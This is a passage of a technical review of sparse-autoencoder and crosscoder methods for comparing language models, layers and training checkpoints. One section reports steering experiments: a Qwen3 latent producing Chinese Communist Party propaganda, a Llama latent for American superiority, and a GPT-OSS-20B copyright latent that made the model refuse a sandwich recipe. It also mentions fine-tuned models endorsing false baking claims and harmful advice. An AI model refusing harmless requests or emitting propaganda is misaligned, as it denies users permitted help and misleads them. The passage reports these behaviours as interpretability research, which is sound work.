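They also compared Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with itself. The relative norms of the non-shared latents were all between 0.492 and 0.506, so the extra term doesn't create false differences between identical models. A comparison with a model fine-tuned on harmless, unrelated text would be a harder test, since almost any fine-tuning shifts the activations a little.

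The steering results also limit what we can conclude from an exclusive latent. When Kassem and colleagues steered the base model with the baking latent, it too endorsed the false claim that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F. Steering with the latents for harmful advice also worked in the base models. These models already responded to the latents' directions, even though they didn't normally use them that way. The latent from a model that had learned to prefer cats had a less specific effect, making the base model express more fondness for animals in general.

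### Models with different architectures

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, February 2026) extended the method to models that don't share an ancestor. It compared Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with Qwen3 8B, and GPT-OSS-20B with a Qwen3 model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. An ordinary crosscoder tends to use its latents for features the models share. Even among the 500 latents most weighted towards Llama, the Qwen decoder vector was still about an eighth as long as the Llama one on average.

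The dedicated feature crosscoder divides its latents into three groups before training. One group reads and reconstructs only model A's activations, another only model B's, and the third is shared. In the main experiments, 5% of the 131,072 latents were exclusive to one model. An exclusive latent's relative norm is 0 or 1 by construction, and the experimenter chooses the number of exclusive latents, so neither the norm nor the number is evidence of a difference between the models.

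In a synthetic test, the new design recovered more of the features truly exclusive to one model than an ordinary crosscoder or one with designated shared latents did, but it usually produced more false positives. Jiralerspong and Bricken consider this a good tradeoff for safety audits, where missing a dangerous feature is worse than checking a harmless one.

For the real models, they used a test that doesn't rely on the crosscoder. They trained a linear map between the two models' activations, used it to translate a latent's direction from A to B, and steered each model with its own version. Claude rated how similar the resulting behaviours were from 1 to 5, and the exclusivity score is 6 minus that rating. A score of 5 was more common among latents from the dedicated groups than among the most extreme latents of an ordinary crosscoder, many of which scored 1. Shared latents scored about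 the same in both designs. A high score can also come from a poor translation, since the map minimises average error and may handle rare directions badly.

Several latents with the maximum score had clear effects:

- **Qwen3 8B:** One latent controls agreement with the positions of the Chinese Communist Party. Strengthening it produced propaganda about Tiananmen Square, and weakening it produced a more truthful answer.
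- **Llama 3.1 8B Instruct:** One latent controls claims of American superiority.
- **GPT-OSS-20B:** One latent controls refusals on copyright grounds. When strengthened, the model refused to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. When weakened, it tried to supply protected text but mostly made it up.

Over 30 prompts, steering with the Chinese and American latents strongly affected the model each latent came from and barely affected the other. The party-alignment latent appeared in all three training runs with different seeds, but the American one appeared in only two. Jiralerspong and Bricken had not expected the copyright latent, which is the kind of discovery they hope the method will lead to. They say that most of the exclusive latents don't correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour, and recommend the method as a first screen.

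In *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (March 2026) compared a small mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its subnetworks, with a small dense model, which uses all its weights on every token. Using a BatchTopK crosscoder with designated shared latents, they found 910 latents exclusive to the mixture-of-experts model, 3,226 exclusive to the dense model and 18,940 shared.

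These counts are weak evidence. The relative norms didn't form three clear groups, so the counts depend on the cutoffs. Chaudhari and colleagues use Minder and colleagues' formula with cutoffs of 0.3 and 0.7. At 0.7, a "dense-only" latent can have a mixture-of-experts decoder vector 60% as long as its dense one. They also haven't checked what the latents mean.

Another problem is that Chaudhari and colleagues compared directions between models they had trained separately. We would expect the cosine between a feature's directions in two such models to be near zero even if both models have the feature. Yet when many shared latents in an ordinary crosscoder had almost perpendicular directions in the two models, they concluded that the crosscoder overstated how much the models share. Designated shared latents must have the same direction in both models, which makes sense for a model and its fine-tuned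 version but not for separately trained models. This may be why the penalty ratio of 0.1 to 0.2 gave poor reconstructions and they had to raise it to about 0.7.

### When features appear during training

A feature can also be missing because the model hasn't learned it yet. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, trained crosscoders on 32 snapshots each of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B, from the random starting weights to the end of training at step 143,000. Each latent has one decoder vector per snapshot, and they treated its length as a sign of how strongly the feature is present. They checked this with linear probes, simple classifiers trained on the activations.

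Most latents followed one of two patterns. Some were already present in the random network, dropped suddenly and recovered around step 128, and then gradually faded. The others mostly began to form around step 1,000, some abruptly and some slowly. The early latents fit Heap and colleagues' finding that SAEs extract single-word latents from untrained networks.

Once formed, most latents persisted, and their decoders stayed above the cutoff in more than 60% of the snapshots. A latent that formed at step 1,000 and lasted to the end would be above the cutoff in 66% of them, because 21 of the 32 snapshots date from step 1,000 or later.

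Directions changed most around step 1,000. For most latents, the directions before and after that point were almost perpendicular, and later changes were gradual. Matching snapshots by direction would therefore count many of these features as disappearing and being replaced.

More complex features tended to peak later, though the correlation was modest (0.31 for 100 latents). In Pythia-6.9B, latents that respond to the previous token appeared mostly between steps 1,000 and 5,000. Induction latents, which continue a repeated sequence, appeared mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000.

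Ge and colleagues also traced which latents help Pythia-160M choose the right verb form after a phrase such as "The teachers near the desk". Latents for plural nouns appeared first, and latents marking the end of modifiers like "near the desk" came later. Different latents contributed most at different stages of training, so a feature can become less important for a task without disappearing from the model.

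### Checklist for a claim of absence

A relative norm near 0 or 1 is a reason to investigate. Before claiming that the other model lacks the feature, researchers should rule out the following alternative explanations.

| Alternative explanation | Check |
|---|---|
| The models differ in activation length or width | Rescale the activations, correct for width, and report the formula and cutoff |
| The penalty removed a weak decoder | Use latent scaling on the reconstruction error, with known shared latents for comparison |
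| Other latents represent the feature | Use latent scaling on the reconstruction, and look for an exclusive latent in the other model that is active on similar inputs |
| The feature is at another layer | Repeat the comparison at nearby layers, or at similar relative depths if the models differ |
| The text never calls for the feature in the other model | Add suitable text, including each model's own chat format |
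| The models use the feature on different inputs | Read each model's latents separately, for example with the swap readout |
| The latent comes from chance or from the new text | Retrain with other seeds, and run a control with the same text but no relevant fine-tuning |
| The other model has the direction but rarely uses it | Steer the other model and see whether the behaviour appears |

A latent that passes every check still supports only a limited claim. When Jiralerspong and Bricken describe a latent for party alignment as exclusive to Qwen, they mean that they found no single direction in Llama, at the layer they studied, that plays the same role. They point out that Llama may still represent the Chinese Communist Party's positions.

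## Telling real splits and merges from effects of dictionary size

A latent can also lack a counterpart because the other dictionary divides the same concept more finely. Suppose the SAE at layer 10 has one latent for Europe, and the SAE at layer 11 has separate latents for France, Germany and other countries. The network may have started representing the countries separately at layer 11, or the second SAE may just have had more latents available for geography.

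The same pattern appears when researchers train a narrow and a wide SAE on a single layer, where the network can't be the cause. This is called feature splitting. Bricken and colleagues found one latent for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. In a larger dictionary, three latents replaced it: one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded plain text.

### A broad latent and a narrow one

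Correlation is a poor test for splits. Suppose latent A is active on 10% of tokens, latent B is active on 2%, and B is only ever active when A is. If both have the value 1 whenever they are active, their correlation is

$$r = \frac{0.02 - 0.10 \times 0.02}{\sqrt{0.10 \times 0.90 \times 0.02 \times 0.98}} = 0.43$$

A and B don't match at a threshold of 0.7, but their conditional frequencies show that they are related. A is active on 100% of B's tokens, and B is active on 20% of A's. Balcells and colleagues call these frequencies necessity and sufficiency.

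Whenever one latent contains another in this way, the correlation is

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{p_B\,(1-p_A)}{p_A\,(1-p_B)}}$$

where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the shares of tokens on which they are active. To reach 0.7, B would have to be active on about 5.2% of tokens, more than half as many as A. If five latents like B divide A's tokens between them, each has a correlation of 0.43 with A, but their sum has a correlation of 1. A study that allows only one-to-one matches would count one latent as lost and five as new.

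Containment also occurs by chance. A latent active on 90% of tokens will be active on about 90% of any unrelated latent's tokens. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) therefore combines several criteria when searching a dictionary for pairs of broad and narrow latents.

| Criterion | Cutoff | A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Broad latent active when the narrow one is (lower confidence bound) | at least 70% | about 100% |
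| Narrow latent active when the broad one is | at most 50% | 20% |
| First frequency divided by the broad latent's overall rate | at least 5 | 10 |

They also require at least 100 joint activations. The confidence bound is lower for small samples, so 90 out of 100 counts as 82.6% and 900 out of 1,000 as 88.0%. In a dictionary of 131,072 latents, they found 114,762 pairs after removing those that skip a level. One chain runs from food to potatoes to hash browns. They searched within a single dictionary, but the same counts would work for two layers or two models run on the same text.

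### When absorption hides a parent

Containment can fail even when one concept includes the other. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) describe a latent in Gemma 2 2B that seems to mean "starts with S". It is active on most tokens that start with S but not on "short", where a latent for that word is active instead. They call this feature absorption.

Feature absorption happens because it lowers the sparsity penalty. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" have perpendicular directions of length 1, and both are present at strength 1. Two separate latents would each activate at 1, for an L1 penalty proportional to 2. A single latent pointing halfway between the two directions can reconstruct the same vector with an activation of 1.41. The "short" latent then carries both features, and the SAE lowers the penalty most by switching the general "starts with S" latent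 off for that word.

Chanin and colleagues reproduced this with four known features and four latents. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When feature 1 occurred only together with feature 0, the latent for feature 0 did not activate whenever feature 1 was present, and the latent for feature 1 pointed along the sum of the two features' directions.

Researchers trained a linear probe on Gemma's activations to recognise words that start with S. The "short" latent had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe's direction, about a fifth of that of the general "starts with S" latent. But it was about five times as active on "short" as the general latent usually is on the words that activate it, so it added a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction. Removing the "short" latent had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first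 letter. When the researchers first removed the probe's direction from the latent, the effect disappeared.

Absorption can therefore make a containment test give a misleading result. If A loses all of B's tokens, it is active on 8% of tokens instead of 10%, and the share of B's tokens on which A is active falls from 100% to zero. A would still have a correlation of 0.88 with an intact copy of itself in another dictionary, so a researcher might accept that match without noticing the missing tokens. Decoder directions don't reliably reveal the link either, since a cosine of 0.12 is far below any usual threshold.

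Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, and more of it in wider and sparser ones. Their measure is conservative because it counts only cases where the general latents are inactive and one other latent clearly dominates. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, where attention has already moved the letter information to another token, so it can't show whether absorption becomes rarer in the last layers.

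Some splits are harmless. One Gemma SAE has a latent for words starting with a lowercase "l" and another for words starting with a capital "L". Together they cover the concept of starting with L, so a researcher who allows several matches can recover it. Such splits were more common in sparser SAEs, which matters for comparisons across layers because the Gemma Scope SAEs that Balagansky and colleagues matched are much sparser at some layers than at others.

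### Comparing layers at several widths

To find out whether a split comes from the network, a researcher can vary the dictionaries and see whether the split remains:

1. Train the same type of SAE on both layers, with the same width and the same number of active latents per token. Retrain each with a new seed to get a baseline.
2. Allow one latent to match several, and check whether the sum of their activations follows the activation of the broad latent.
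3. Compute both conditional frequencies for each candidate pair. Where a narrow latent seems to fall outside a broad one, look for absorption.
4. Repeat the comparison at several widths, and with more than one level of sparsity at each width.

An invented example shows why the last step is necessary.

| Width | Layer 10 | Layer 11 |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | Europe | Europe |
| 16,384 | Europe | France, Germany and others |
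| 65,536 | France, Germany and others | France, Germany and others |

Using only width 16,384, we would conclude that Europe splits between the layers. The other widths show that both layers distinguish the countries, and that the SAE at layer 11 does so with fewer latents. There may still be a real difference between the layers. For example, if the country directions are stronger at layer 11, separating them there reduces the reconstruction error more, but this is a change in strength rather than a new feature.

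If layer 10 had only the Europe latent at every dictionary width, the evidence for a real split would be much stronger. A linear probe for France at layer 10 would be a further check because it doesn't depend on a dictionary, but a probe can find information that the network doesn't use.

Apparent merges also need to be checked against dictionary size, because a small dictionary can combine concepts that a larger one separates. Peng and colleagues found a latent in a dictionary of 4,096 latents that responds to the word "transform", the Transformers films and electrical transformers. In the dictionary of 131,072, each has its own latent. If the small dictionary came from a later layer than the large one, a researcher might wrongly conclude that the network had merged the three concepts.

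### The case against a correct level of detail

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask and colleagues argue that dictionaries don't settle on one level of detail as they get wider, which would make repeating the comparison at several widths less useful. A canonical set of units would be unique, complete and atomic (its units don't divide into smaller ones). They tested completeness and atomicity, mainly with eight SAEs for layer 8 of GPT-2 small, ranging from 768 to 98,304 latents.

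Stitching tests whether a smaller SAE is complete by moving latents into it from a larger one. If adding a latent improves the smaller SAE's reconstruction, the latent carries information that the smaller SAE lacked. If adding it makes the reconstruction worse, the smaller SAE already represents that information, and the new latent duplicates it.

Testing every combination would take too long, so they sorted the larger SAE's latents by their highest decoder cosine similarity with any latent in the smaller SAE. On GPT-2, latents below 0.7 tended to improve the reconstruction when added to the smaller SAE, and they called these novel latents. They called the rest reconstruction latents and swapped them in groups for the similar latents in the smaller SAE. Adding the novel latents and then swapping the others turned one SAE into the next size up, and on average both steps reduced the error.

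Of the 1,536 latents in the larger SAE, 657 have no close counterpart in the smaller SAE, which has 768 latents. One of the 657 responds to "make sure", and its nearest counterparts in the smaller SAE have cosine similarities of only about 0.3. On tokens where this latent is active, the smaller SAE's error rises from 2.70 to 3.29, while the larger SAE's rises from 2.23 to 2.52. A small dictionary can therefore lack a latent for information that the network represents.

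Some reconstruction latents resembled several latents in the smaller SAE, which suggests that larger dictionaries also combine concepts. Suppose a network has six features, one for each of three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six latents can describe a blue square with two active latents, "blue" and "square". A dictionary with nine latents can have one for each combination, so it needs only one active latent. The sparsity penalty therefore favours the larger dictionary, even though the network has only six features.

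An apparent merge between layers can also be an effect of dictionary size. Suppose the layer-10 dictionary has separate latents for "blue" and "square", and the layer-11 dictionary has one for "blue square". An MLP block may have computed the combination, since Lindsey and colleagues' crosscoder results suggest that MLP blocks build more abstract latents from simpler ones. But if a wider dictionary at layer 10 also has a "blue square" latent, the combination isn't new at layer 11.

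To test whether SAE latents are atomic, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the decoder directions of the GPT-2 SAE with 49,152 latents. The meta-SAE had 2,304 meta-latents and used about four of them to describe each direction. For example, it broke down a latent for Albert Einstein into science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E.

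The meta-SAE explained 55.47% of the variance in the directions. When GPT-4o mini was given only the descriptions of a latent's components, it picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size. Replacing their directions with the closest ones from that SAE reduced reconstruction quality only slightly.

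These results show that many latents in a wide SAE are not atomic, but they don't rule out atomic features in the network, because absorption would produce much the same result. If GPT-2 had a real Einstein feature that always occurred with features for science and Germany, the SAE could combine them all in one latent. The meta-SAE would then find the general features, and what is specific to Einstein could be part of the 45% it doesn't explain.

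The SAEs were also under strong pressure to combine features. The average number of active latents per token was 35 at width 768 and between 39 and 44 at all larger widths, up to 98,304. We can't tell from these SAEs whether a wide dictionary allowed to use more latents per token would combine features as much. Leask and colleagues leave open whether canonical units exist and recommend choosing the width that suits the task.

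### The atomic theory

Peng and colleagues take the opposite view. They assume that a model represents every input x as a sparse sum of fixed directions:

$$f(x) = A\,z(x)$$

The columns of A are M atomic directions of length one, and z(x) lists how strongly each atom is present. No value is negative, and at most K are above zero. The directions must also be distinct enough that different combinations give clearly different vectors:

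$$\lVert A v \rVert \ge \gamma \lVert v \rVert \quad \text{for every } v \text{ with at most } 2K \text{ nonzero entries}$$

where γ is a positive constant. The difference between two combinations of K atoms has at most 2K nonzero entries, so this condition allows the atoms to be recovered from f(x) even though M is much larger than the number of dimensions.

Their uniqueness theorem shows that if the inputs are varied enough, no other dictionary describes f exactly with as few latents and as few active at once. An exact dictionary with fewer than M latents must have at least 2K active on some inputs, and every exact dictionary must have at least K active on some inputs.

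"Varied enough" is a demanding condition because every set of K atoms must occur together, with strengths that vary freely. The nine-latent dictionary for coloured shapes works only because the data don't meet this condition. If every blue square is equally blue and equally square, one latent describes them all. If the two strengths vary independently, one direction can't represent both a strongly blue, faintly square input and a faintly blue, strongly square one. Whether real text is varied enough is therefore central to deciding between the two accounts. Synonyms, set phrases and facts that always go together are evidence that it isn't.

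A real SAE is smaller than M and reconstructs imperfectly, so Peng and colleagues prove a second result, the recovery principle. If $p_i$ is how often atom i is present, and we number the atoms from most to least common, a dictionary of width m recovers atom i whenever

$$p_i \ge C \sum_{j=m+1}^{M} p_j$$

The sum is the total frequency of the atoms that don't fit into the dictionary, and C is a constant that doesn't depend on m or M. As m grows, the sum shrinks and the dictionary recovers more atoms, starting with the most common. The proof assumes that the SAE uses the right sparsity K and comes close to the lowest possible error, and that each atom appears reasonably often without any given other atom.

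The theorem's guarantee is weak. If an atom's frequency falls with the square of its rank, the number of atoms guaranteed to be recovered grows only with the square root of the dictionary's width, so a dictionary 100 times as wide is guaranteed to recover only ten times as many. In simulations, SAEs recovered a much larger share than the theorem guarantees.

A parent feature such as "pet" breaks the last assumption, because it is present whenever "cat" is. A third theorem covers such families, and says that a large enough dictionary has latents that are active on the same inputs as the parent and each child. It doesn't guarantee their directions, because the same activation has several equally sparse descriptions:

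$$z_p a_p + z_c a_c = (z_p + \lambda z_c)\,a_p + z_c\,(a_c - \lambda a_p)$$

For any λ of zero or more, both versions have the same latents active on the same inputs, but the child's direction differs.

Peng and colleagues explain feature splitting by how many latents the SAE can spare for a family.

| Latents available | What they represent | Active on a cat text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "pet", mixed with some "cat" and "dog" | the mixed latent |
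| 2 | "pet + cat" and "pet + dog" | "pet + cat" |
| 3 | "pet", "cat" and "dog" | "pet" and "cat" |

With two latents, neither is active on all pets, so the parent seems to have split. With three latents, the parent returns. But the three-latent solution needs two active latents per text, while the two-latent solution needs only one, so an SAE that allows too few active latents per text may keep the split however wide it is.

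### Three tests on embedding models

They tested the theory on two text-embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b. An embedding model turns a whole text into one vector. For each model, they trained TopK SAEs on about 90 million embeddings, at nine widths from 512 to 131,072. The number of active latents rose with width, from 32 to 128.

**Latents should persist in larger dictionaries.** At width 4,096, 72.6% of the Gemini latents and 69.4% of the Nemotron latents had a match with a decoder cosine of at least 0.7 in every larger dictionary. When latents were matched by activation correlation instead, the shares were 59.7% and 66.4%. Common latents were more likely to persist, as the recovery principle predicts. Larger SAEs had about as many broad latents as smaller SAEs, plus many narrow ones, so widening the dictionary didn't make all latents more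 specific.

A match at 0.7 doesn't show that a latent is atomic, though. If "pet" and "cat" have perpendicular directions, an equal mixture of them has a cosine of 0.71 with each, so it would count as a match for either. One latent in the dictionary of 2,048 is mainly a mixture of "words starting with ab" (weight 0.85) and "words starting with a" (weight 0.36). It would probably still match the purer "ab" latent in the largest dictionary.

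**Dictionaries trained on different data should share latents.** Peng and colleagues compared SAEs with 16,384 latents trained on five collections of text, including one built from Wikipedia and one that excluded it. Between 26% and 59% of the latents matched, compared with at most 15% of principal components (the perpendicular directions along which the data vary most).

This rules out the explanation that any method would find the same directions in these datasets. But principal components are a weak baseline. Training dictionaries of the same width on the same data with different random seeds would show how much of the disagreement comes from the data.

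**Parent concepts should return at large widths.** This prediction was tested on words grouped by their first letters, cities by country and continent, and species by biological classification. For each category, the single best latent was chosen on part of the data and tested on the rest. At every level of all three hierarchies, the average score was highest at width 65,536 or 131,072.

For words beginning with "a", the share on which the best "a" latent was active dips and then recovers, as predicted. The table gives these shares.

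| Width | Active latents per text | "ab" words | "ap" words | "as" words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 96.2% | 87.7% | 99.3% |
| 2,048 | 32 | 23.6% | 33.9% | 38.8% |
| 131,072 | 128 | 95.0% | 93.2% | 98.0% |

However, the largest SAE is wider than the others and also has four times as many active latents. When Peng and colleagues gave the smaller SAEs 128 active latents too, the dip disappeared. They conclude that splitting may come mainly from too few active latents. This fits the "pet" example, but it means the parent's return is not clear evidence of an effect of width alone. When comparing two layers, it therefore seems worth checking whether an apparent split persists with more active latents before concluding anything about the network.

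### How much changes with the seed

Peng and colleagues also retrained three of the Gemini SAEs with a different random seed.

| Width | Match after retraining | Match in every larger dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 91.8% | 59.2% |
| 4,096 | 87.0% | 72.6% |
| 32,768 | 54.5% | 48.5% |

At width 32,768, almost half of the latents have no match in an SAE of the same width retrained with a different seed. The share that persists in the two larger dictionaries is 89% of this reseed baseline, so the change of seed alone can explain most of the missing matches. At width 512, persistence is 64% of the baseline, so width may have a larger real effect there, though these latents had to match in eight larger dictionaries rather than two.

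The falling share is compatible with the recovery principle, since the number of matching latents still rises, from 470 to 3,564 to 17,856. The theory guarantees recovery of only the most common atoms, and most latents in a wide dictionary are rare. But it explains little about the other half of the latents, which don't match. They may be rare atoms that the SAE recovers only sometimes, mixtures of atoms, or different choices of direction within a shared subspace, as *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* found in GPT-2.

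The persistence of latents across dictionary sizes also doesn't show which of the two accounts is right. Leask and colleagues deny that any one width gives a complete list of atomic units, but this is compatible with many latents staying nearly the same across widths. Their own SAEs contain many latents with close counterparts at other widths, including a pair with a cosine similarity of 0.99.

### Predictions for layers and models

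The atomic theory's assumption applies to one representation at a time, so two layers need not have the same atoms, and a later layer may well have new ones. But if an atom is common at both layers, large enough dictionaries with suitable sparsity should recover it at both. Splits that appear at one width should then disappear as width and the number of active latents increase. Where features form families, researchers should look for matching activations, because the theory doesn't imply that directions will match.

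If there is no privileged level of detail, splits should keep appearing as dictionaries grow, and the number of matches between two layers should depend on the chosen settings. Matches could still be common at any one setting, because two SAEs trained on the same text under the same sparsity pressure may both learn a combined "blue square" latent. A match between layers or models is therefore weak evidence that the latent is atomic.

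Peng and colleagues compare their two models. They suggest that different models may have different directions but share the same atoms, so that one model computes Az(x) and another A′z(x). The two dictionaries, each with 131,072 latents, share about 11,000 at an activation correlation threshold of 0.7 and about 27,000 at 0.5. The shared latents include ones for mechanical bearings, trade tariffs and comments in source code.

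These matches are about 8% and 21% of each dictionary. The unmatched latents can't be counted as a difference between the models without a reseed baseline, and the widest SAE that Peng and colleagues retrained has 32,768 latents. The texts also came from datasets that Nvidia used to fine-tune Nemotron, so other text might give a different result. A more direct test would be to check whether splits between the models disappear as the dictionaries grow, which a count of matches doesn't show.

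The evidence for the layers of a language model is indirect and mixed. Peng and colleagues name residual streams as a natural next step. Gerasimov and colleagues found that widening a dictionary made its latents more reproducible at one layer of GPT-2 and much less so at one layer of Pythia-160M. Chanin and colleagues found more absorption at width 65,536 than at 16,384 in Gemma 2 2B, which seems to contradict the prediction that parents return.

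Peng and colleagues could reply that those SAEs are still too narrow or use too few active latents. Without an independent way to find the right sparsity, they could give that reply whenever a parent is missing. They suggest one possible guide, which is that the wrong sparsity makes decoder directions more similar. For latents that respond to words starting with "a", the median cosine similarity fell from 0.144 at width 32,768 to 0.008 at 131,072, where the SAE also had twice as many active latents. If researchers used this similarity to set the sparsity before looking for splits, and a common parent still did not return in very wide dictionaries, that would be evidence against the theory.
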